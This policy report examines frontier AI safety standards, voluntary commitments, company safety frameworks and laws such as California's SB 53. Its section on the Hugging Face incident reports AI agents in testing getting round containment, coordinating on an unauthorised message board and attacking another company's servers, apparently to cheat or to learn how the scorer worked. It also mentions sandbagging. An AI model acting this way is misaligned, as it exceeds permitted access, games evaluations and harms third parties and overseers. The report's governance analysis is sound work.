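# Safety and Security Standards for Frontier AI Developers: Voluntary Norms and Regulators' Expectations

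## What would count as a safety or security standard

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. Since 2023 these companies have made public promises about how they will test and secure their models, and legislators have begun to write parts of those promises into law. Whether the promises count as standards depends on the definition, and people in this field use the word loosely, for anything from a page on a company's website to a specification that a committee spent years agreeing on.

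Even defining which companies count as frontier AI developers is hard. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of safety practices issued just before the first international AI safety summit, defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a company's promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than the best one it already had. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's public archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning, and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Numerical thresholds are easy to apply but go out of date, so the legislature told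 a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027.

### Safety and security

The UK government defined safety as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". For a frontier developer, this chiefly means keeping the model from causing serious harm or enabling a person to cause it. Security means preventing anyone from stealing or tampering with the model, and keeping the model within the scope its developer has permitted. In 2023 the White House listed safety and security under separate headings. The safety heading included red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The security heading included protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

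Safety and security can fail independently. A model that gives a customer expert help with a weapon has failed on safety even if its weights are secure, and a theft of weights is a security failure even if the thief never runs the model. In practice, security failures tend to lead to safety failures, because anyone who copies the weights can try to remove the model's safeguards. The thief may not need to, since, as the UK government pointed out, the theft can happen before the developer has added them.

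A model that goes beyond its permitted scope is hard to classify as a safety or a security problem. The White House listed a model's capacity to copy itself as a safety concern. But security engineers already use the same methods that would contain such a model (isolation, limits on access, monitoring) against human intruders, which is a fair reason to count containment as security. Safety and security can also conflict. Outsiders judge safety from what a developer publishes, but SB 53 lets a developer redact whatever would endanger its cybersecurity, provided that it describes and justifies the redaction and keeps the full text for five years.

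### The forms a rule can take

The table below ranks the forms of rule from weakest to strongest by what a developer stands to lose for breaking them.

| Form | What it is | Who writes it | What follows a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | A rule that a company sets for itself and can change alone | The company | Whatever its management decides | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 |
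| Voluntary commitment | A public promise that no law required | Companies, often with a government as broker | Damage to reputation; at worst, a claim that the promise misled people | The 2023 promise to the White House to guard unreleased model weights |
| Industry norm | A practice that most frontier developers follow and expect of one another, written down or not | Nobody in particular; it spreads by imitation | Criticism from peers, staff and customers | Publishing a safety report, or "system card", with a major new model |
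| Technical standard | A written specification, adopted through a recognised procedure, against which someone can check conformity | Committees of a standards body | Loss of a certificate, and of contracts that demand one | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages AI |
| Code of practice | A document that industry helps to write under a law and that signatories may use to show compliance | Experts whom a public authority convenes, with industry | The signatory must show compliance some other way; the legal duty remains | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
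| Law | A binding rule with the state behind it | A legislature | Penalties or court orders | California's SB 53 |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. A norm that every competitor watches may bind a company more tightly than a promise it signed and forgot, and a technical standard does not bind anyone if no customer asks for it. The list is also incomplete. The UK government's menu of practices fits none of the six rows, because ministers wrote it but expressly declined to recommend any particular combination.

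A company's promise remains voluntary even when a head of state signs it. Seven companies made the first White House promises in July 2023. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, noted that the promises left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, is also voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies' promises in the Paris Declaration of November 2026 are voluntary too. The Dutch government's copy of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. Among other things, the developers promised to have a means of shutting down their models, including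 during training and internal use.

One document can take several of these forms at once. OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework as company policy. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites the same framework as progress on promises OpenAI made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Safety frameworks like this one set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. By September 2025, California's legislature was calling their publication an "industry best practice", in other words a norm. The legislature also found that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough, and it made publication a legal duty for large developers. OpenAI still writes its own framework and may amend it, but the company can now face a civil penalty for breaking it.

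The main instruments so far:

- 21 July 2023: White House voluntary AI commitments
- 27 October 2023: UK *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*
- December 2023: ISO/IEC 42001
- 21 May 2024: Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul
- 10 July 2025: EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice
- 29 September 2025: California SB 53
- December 2025: New York RAISE Act
- 29 September 2026: White House accord
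- 9 November 2026: Paris Declaration on AI safety and security

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models ran as agents, using tools to work through many steps without a person directing each one, and OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents got round these restrictions and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained limited private data, though some agents declined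 to take part. OpenAI's account of the motive stressed attempts to cheat by looking up solutions, while Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The failures in OpenAI's own safeguards matter more for policy. OpenAI had monitoring that, by its later estimate, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it had not switched that monitoring on for these tests. One of its teams had also seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled an earlier security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. No outsider could have learned either fact from a published promise, and debate turned to ways of checking what developers do. METR, the nonprofit evaluator where Wijk and Cotra work, called for independent investigations into the root causes of such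 behaviour, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By 9 September OpenAI's own head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), was asking Congress for mandatory requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and conceding that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules". He based his case on the models' growing capability and did not mention Hugging Face, so the incident was probably one of several causes of the shift.

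### Four tests

For a regulator or a customer, a promise counts as a standard when several developers share it, it is specific, an outsider can check it, and breaking it has consequences. These four tests apply to every row of the table, including the laws.

Whether developers share a standard is the easiest criterion to establish, but also the easiest to overrate. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a standard can have a large gap in coverage if even one or two are missing. For instance, Google, Meta and xAI do not appear on the Dutch government's list of signatories to the Paris Declaration, although published versions of the list differ.

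The UK government offered a usable criterion for specificity in 2023. A company should define its risk thresholds so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. The government also doubted that anyone could yet write tests reliable enough to catch every risk. In July 2026, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there was still no settled science of frontier assessment, and no set of industry standards for turning test findings into changes in how companies deploy their models. A precise rule might fix a bad measurement in place, but that seems a better argument for revising a standard often than for settling for vague promises for now.

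A standard can have legal force and still be imprecise. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets the company choose the thresholds. The Paris signatories committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. They also promised to build a common framework, but most of its technical standards had yet to be developed.

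Outside checks vary in how independent they are. The review of the Hugging Face incident was a real check. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, took no payment and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, the review did not cover its plans for repair, and they had access because OpenAI had agreed to it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy described access to frontier models in general similarly, as something that companies grant at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time.

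A standard has consequences if someone other than the developer can impose a penalty, and if that penalty is large enough for the developer to notice. SB 53 meets the first condition, since California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But that is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face the penalty.

The payment-card industry's security standard passes all four tests. Visa, Mastercard and three other card networks issued the common Data Security Standard in 2004, and it applies to any shop that takes their cards. Its rules are concrete. For example, a shop may not keep the short security code printed on a card once the bank has approved the payment, even in encrypted form. The largest shops undergo a yearly assessment, normally by an assessor approved by the networks' joint council, while small ones mostly fill in a self-assessment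 questionnaire. If a shop breaks the rules, the network can fine the bank that handles its payments, and the bank passes the fine on under its contract. In the worst case, the shop can no longer take cards. The networks created this system by contract, not statute, although Nevada later wrote the standard into state law.

The scheme works because a shop needs the card networks more than they need the shop. No private body has comparable leverage over frontier developers. The four tests show whether a standard exists, but passing them does not prove that it protects anyone. Target, a US retailer, said it was certified as compliant in September 2013; within three months thieves had taken the details of some 40 million cards from its systems. Judging whether a standard is good is harder in AI because the measurements are still poor.

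The seventh of the 2023 White House commitments is at the other extreme. Companies promised to prioritize research on the risks that AI poses to society, and committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, protecting children and "working to proactively manage the risks of AI". This commitment passes the test of sharing, since every company that signed the list accepted it, but it fails the others. It is too vague for an auditor to know what evidence to request. A company with one safety researcher and a company with five hundred could both claim to have kept it, and observers could disagree about whether either had.

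Two other commitments on the same list are better candidates for a standard. The third commits a company to limiting access to unreleased model weights to staff whose jobs require it, and to running a programme to detect insider threats. The sixth commits it to publishing a report with each significant new model, covering the safety evaluations it ran and the model's limitations. Anyone can check online whether that report exists, but only people inside the company, or auditors it lets in, can find out who has access to the weights. Neither the companies nor the White House named anyone who would penalise a company for breaking either commitment.

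## What company safety frameworks have in common

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. The evaluator METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and most of the others came after companies promised frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The fullest comparison is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which covers all twelve. The companies agree closely on the general design, but much less on how dangerous a model must be before they act or what they must then do.

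### How a framework works

The frameworks centre on a promise that if a model turns out to be capable of something dangerous, the company will add protections before it goes further. Anthropic (2026) explained that it made this promise conditional because it was planning for risks that did not exist when it wrote the policy.

The company starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could plausibly use its AI to cause great harm. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members, at the time of its report on thresholds, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It describes two ways to build a threat model. Analysts may pick a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that causes a financial crash, and ask how AI could help an attacker cause it. Or they may pick something the model does well and ask how an attacker could exploit it.

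The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Testers then have to determine whether a model has reached the threshold. A casual test can understate a model's ability, because a determined user may give it better tools or more attempts. Some companies therefore promise to draw out the most that the model can do. OpenAI also lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in tests than it would in real use, as a subject for research.

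When a model crosses the threshold, the company must protect the weights against theft and restrict what users can get out of the model, for example with classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Then it decides whether to release the model, hold it back or stop developing it. The Forum treats this as a second threshold, based on the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. OpenAI's test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. That wording is open to interpretation, so it matters who decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

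Under the 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other AI systems already pose. This extra scrutiny is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will find that argument easy to believe.

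### Where the twelve agree

METR read the published documents, recorded which of nine elements each one contained, and quoted the relevant passages. All twelve companies described safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability, and how they would update the document. All but Naver, a South Korean internet company, covered the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine gave conditions for holding back a release. Eight gave conditions for stopping development, and Amazon and xAI were among the four that did not. Seven promised to draw out a model's full abilities in testing.

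Two of the elements that all twelve frameworks share, accountability and updating, are also among the easiest for a company to include. METR recorded whether each element was present but did not grade its strength, and its definition of accountability includes mere intentions. METR also has some stake in the result because it came up with the idea for these frameworks. Its quotations are more useful than its counts because readers can compare the companies' wording.

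The frameworks cover different dangers, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Meta covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks, while Cohere, a Canadian developer, concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. The Forum reported an emerging consensus on three domains: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. But its evidence was that every member covers at least two of the three, so two members might share only one.

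Definitions of catastrophe also differ. The Forum defines it as severe harm to many people, or damage in the tens of billions of dollars. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic reserves the term for harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses the legal definition in a separate compliance document.

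OpenAI has two documents as well. Its Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its Frontier Governance Framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the EU's code of practice specifies. Anyone comparing companies now has to check which of a company's frameworks they are reading.

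### Measuring risk against a baseline

A threshold usually describes how much help a model gives an attacker, so the company must choose a baseline to compare that help with. For biological weapons, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a hypothetical world without generative AI. Amazon measures what a model adds to other publicly available research and tools, so its baseline rises whenever somebody releases a better tool.

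According to the Forum, a fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful company while others proceed with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline, which counts only the additional or "marginal" risk, allows what the Forum called "risk creep". Suppose five developers release models one after another, and each release raises the chance of a certain attack by 10 per cent from its previous level. Each developer can fairly call its own contribution small, but together the releases have raised the chance by about 61 per cent.

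The Forum was candid in leaving the choice open and suggesting that the industry might harmonise its practice, but its members are the companies that would have to accept the stricter baseline. Its report surveys what they do and leaves the methods of evaluation and mitigation to separate technical reports. The survey is good evidence of what the large developers accept but does little to show that this is enough.

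### Four frameworks on cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are a useful risk for comparing the frameworks' wording, partly because the worst known incidents of 2026 were cyberattacks. The table uses the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework, and the Google DeepMind and xAI texts that METR compared in December 2025. OpenAI's entry on outside review also covers a later arrangement, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Since November 2026, four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) have been assessing the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring.

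| Developer | Trigger | Safeguard | Outside review | Holding back, and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | None specific to cyber | Compulsory only for a heavily redacted report on a model that has passed the automated-research threshold, or when the trust asks | Promises delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided | High: full safeguards before release, security controls during development. Critical: safeguards during development too | Four embedded assessors | Holds a model back until safeguards suffice, but may adjust this if a rival releases a risky model |
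| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Weight security and limits on deployment | A stated intention | Conditions for halting both release and development |
| xAI | No cyber threshold | A basic policy of refusing harmful requests | Third parties test the models' hacking ability | Conditions for halting release, none for halting development |

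Google DeepMind's trigger is hard to apply because it depends on how much harm to expect in the world. Two testers could agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether it had reached the threshold. OpenAI's wording is closer to something a tester could observe, though "reasonably hardened" is a matter of opinion. The most concrete thresholds come from other companies. Meta's is met if a model can find and exploit, for much less than the black-market price, flaws in popular software that would take expert teams a month or more to find. Magic, a small developer of coding models, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

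xAI explained its lack of a threshold by saying that independent tests put its models below a human professional at realistic hacking tasks. It promised to reassess the risk in future releases. Anthropic's case is odder. In its policy of May 2025 it named cyber operations as a capability that might need stronger safeguards, and put off defining a threshold until it had investigated further. The July 2026 version lists four dangerous capabilities, and cyber is not among them. Yet after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A missing threshold does not mean that Anthropic has no protection against cyber misuse, because it describes the policy as only one part of its approach to safety. It does mean that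 the policy gives an outsider nothing to hold the company to on this risk.

### Anthropic's third version

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, explains that under this policy Anthropic would pause if it could not put the protections for the next level in place in time.

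Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, dated 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not commit to the industry list unilaterally. The two lists can differ widely. For models that could help a well-funded team create new biological weapons, the July text recommends that developers have security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 protections, over a wider range of uses.

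Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a Risk Report published every three to six months. In each report, the company must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk.

Anthropic had several reasons for the change. Thresholds had proved vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. Governments had moved slowly. The most demanding safeguards might also be impossible for any single company to achieve, and Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states was not currently possible. It could have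 defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. Its underlying worry was that if one developer paused and the others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models.

GovAI worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Under the new text, Anthropic promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is that it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is that it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing case for safety, in which event Anthropic will meet or exceed their standard. Neither promise applies if a single careless rival has a comparable model, and a careless rival is what Anthropic says it fears.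 "Highly capable" covers only models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost, or that have dramatically sped up AI progress. A model that was dangerous only because it could help design a new pathogen would not trigger either promise.

Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and since April the policy has stated clearly that it may. But every company is free to pause without writing it down. The new policy also has a clause that pushes standards up. If a competitor finds a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. The rewrite probably describes more honestly what Anthropic would do under pressure, but it also removed the clearest sentence by which an outsider could have judged the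 company.

### Allowances for what rivals do

OpenAI had added a clause about competitors' releases ten months earlier, in its April 2025 framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The company had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk. In The Decoder's narrower reading, OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall level of risk did not increase.

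OpenAI's default rule is to hold back a dangerous model until the safeguards are good enough, though a rival's release may exempt it from that rule. Anthropic commits to a delay only if the competitive situation allows one.

Such allowances make the most sense when the dangerous capability is already widely available. If anyone can download a model that gives expert help with a certain kind of attack, another company protects very few people by withholding the same help. The allowances make less sense when the rival sells its model only to vetted customers, or when nobody has tested how dangerous that model is. A company that wants to release its own product is also badly placed to judge which case applies. OpenAI's proviso about overall risk would help only if someone could measure overall risk, and the Forum described most estimates of frontier risk as qualitative.

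RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI called on leading developers to agree on common thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one, so that careful companies do not lose out commercially. OpenAI proposed that developers should first have to prove they can monitor what their models do. It suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the nearest thing to a scale of general ability. Perplexity is easy to compute, but it does not measure whether a model can hack a bank, and OpenAI accepted that measures of intelligence do not guarantee control.

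### Revisions after the summer of 2026

The Hugging Face attack exposed a weakness in the usual design, in which developers wrote most of their safeguards for release. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, a model at the High threshold needed only "appropriate security controls" during development. *Path to Astra* announced that OpenAI had placed a model at Critical for the first time, on 1 September. That model was Astra, which OpenAI had already said took no part in the attack. So models that OpenAI had not rated Critical broke into another company's servers during internal testing.

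OpenAI responded on 18 August with *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which linked the incident and the early evidence about Astra to a need for stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. The company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It had made a new form of close monitoring, which adds about 20 per cent to computing costs, compulsory for its most capable training runs. When OpenAI rated Astra two weeks later, it still used the April 2025 definition of Critical.

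By November the emphasis had shifted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment once the public has access. Anthropic's revision of 8 July came too early to take account of the attack. It changed the automated-research threshold and the handling of Risk Reports.

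### The frameworks and the four tests

The frameworks are similar in structure but much less so in content. Most of the leading developers track automated AI research, for example, but a model could meet OpenAI's High threshold for it and fall well short of Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's. OpenAI's High threshold is a model whose effect equals giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds is a model that can do the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at about the same cost. Anthropic's is met if AI replaces its whole research staff, or if the pace of progress doubles and AI has plausibly contributed to the doubling.

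A framework can set specific thresholds, as xAI's does. The company will release a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, and lies less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Observers with access to the tests would agree on whether a model had passed, but the honesty threshold is very low, since a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would meet it. Anthropic, by contrast, admitted that the idea behind its automated-research threshold was hard to turn into a measurement, and revised the threshold in April and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace level.

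Outside checks remain mostly at the companies' discretion. Anthropic has strict written criteria for reviewers, who may hold no financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on developers like it for their success. But in February it said that its models did not yet require an external review. It also promises a roughly annual third-party check on whether it followed its own procedures, but the check does not cover whether the results were safe.

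The consequences of falling short are weaker still, because a company can amend its framework. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes were improvements, such as giving the trust power to demand an outside review, but others made the policy easier to satisfy. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's restrictions, and much less from the few employees who could steal the weights. That may well be right, but Anthropic did not need any regulator or customer to agree before it changed the standard.

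## Whether companies keep their voluntary commitments

Frontier developers have made joint safety promises to the White House from July 2023, at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and in Paris in November 2026. They have a mixed record of keeping promises that produce public evidence, such as a published framework or a report on a new model. Outsiders know very little about whether developers keep the other promises, including those to protect model weights.

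### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments. Companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks with governments and one another, guard unreleased weights, reward outsiders who find flaws, help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, report on significant new models, research risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. xAI never joined. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

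The July signatories' commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry's current best, so a company whose new model merely matched the leader had not committed to publishing a report on it. In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own best model.

At Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine had already made promises to the White House. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, are not among the twenty signatories.

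The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is more demanding than the White House list. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Companies could change their approach as the science developed if they explained the changes publicly.

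The Paris call for AI safety and security (titled a declaration in the Dutch government's copy) dates from 9 November 2026. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), the Canadian prime minister's office named six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list differs, perhaps because the call is open to new signatories.

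BetaKit reported that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not sign. xAI is not on the Canadian list either. The US Treasury secretary did attend the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers promised to provide a means of shutdown, publish what they know about their models' capabilities, limitations and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and strengthen internal oversight. All signatories agreed to put non-sensitive evaluation results in a public repository, in a standard format.

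It will be easy to check whether the repository exists. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's communiqué set no timetable or sanctions, so nobody can yet say a company is late. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he didn't object to the declaration's contents, but that such promises would never work without regulators to follow them up, because they had not worked before. The record of earlier commitments is somewhat better than he suggested.

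### The frameworks due by February 2025

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check because it had a deadline, the Paris summit in February 2025. A copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from March 2025 lists eleven companies with frameworks. One of them, Magic, had signed only in February, so at most ten of the original sixteen signatories met the deadline. Those ten include xAI, whose framework was still a draft. METR listed Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having published none. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung was not among the companies with a framework.

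Of the companies that missed the deadline, METR had added only Nvidia to its count by December 2025, for a total of twelve out of twenty. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, was still urging Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) to publish full frameworks. Mistral had missed the deadline but still signed the Paris call four months later.

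The promise still seems to have had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul, but the other seven of the ten published theirs afterwards, most of them without any law requiring it. Some might have done so anyway, but the deadline governments had announced at the summit gave them a reason to publish by a particular date. The White House commitments had no comparable deadline.

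### Late reports and delayed access

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. But Google's promise to the White House to report on significant releases has no exception for experimental ones. Google was also promoting the model as a leader on common benchmarks, so it could hardly argue that the model was too weak to count. It therefore appears to have broken its promise, though only briefly.

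OpenAI had a better defence the following month, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it would not publish one because the model was not a frontier model. OpenAI was probably right under the July 2023 wording, since it already offered stronger reasoning models. But that wording lets developers decide which of their own models are powerful enough to need a report, and a weaker model that is cheap and widely used can still do harm.

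Access for government testers also came late. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction. His objection to duplicated testing was reasonable, but raising it before the summit would have been more useful. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, it said the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

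### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most systematic check on the 2023 promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the White House's own words, and applied them to all sixteen signatories. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The two scorers agreed 75.6 per cent of the time, and the whole team resolved their disagreements by discussion.

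The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 per cent and Google at 76.7 per cent, while Apple scored lowest at 13.3 per cent. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, high scores are weak evidence that the commitments changed companies' behaviour. The study also has no scores from before July 2023 for comparison.

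Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, whichever of the paper's two averages is used. The abstract gives an average of 17 per cent, with eleven companies on zero, while the results section gives 22.9 per cent. The averages differ because the paper lists Palantir among the companies with zero but gives it full marks in the detailed table. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 66.7 per cent.

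A zero means only that the search found no adequate public document, so the scores don't show that most of these companies leave their weights unprotected. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and they have good reasons to keep security arrangements private. Some of the sixteen hardly develop models. Wang and colleagues replied that public evidence showed at least one company meeting each security indicator, so others could probably say more without putting themselves at risk. That argument is persuasive for disclosing whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, but less so for disclosing how the programme works.

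High scores, by contrast, can overstate compliance. OpenAI earned points by stating that it had a secure research environment and access controls, but nobody inspected them for the study. The difference between having safeguards and using them can matter a great deal. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had suitable monitoring but had not switched it on for the tests concerned.

The scores also depend on how the researchers read vague wording. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though Wang and colleagues noted that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A stricter reader could have refused Meta that point. Only Google and Inflection received the point for "empowering" their trust and safety teams, because the researchers wanted evidence that a team had adequate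 resources or real authority. A more lenient reader could have given this point to most of the signatories.

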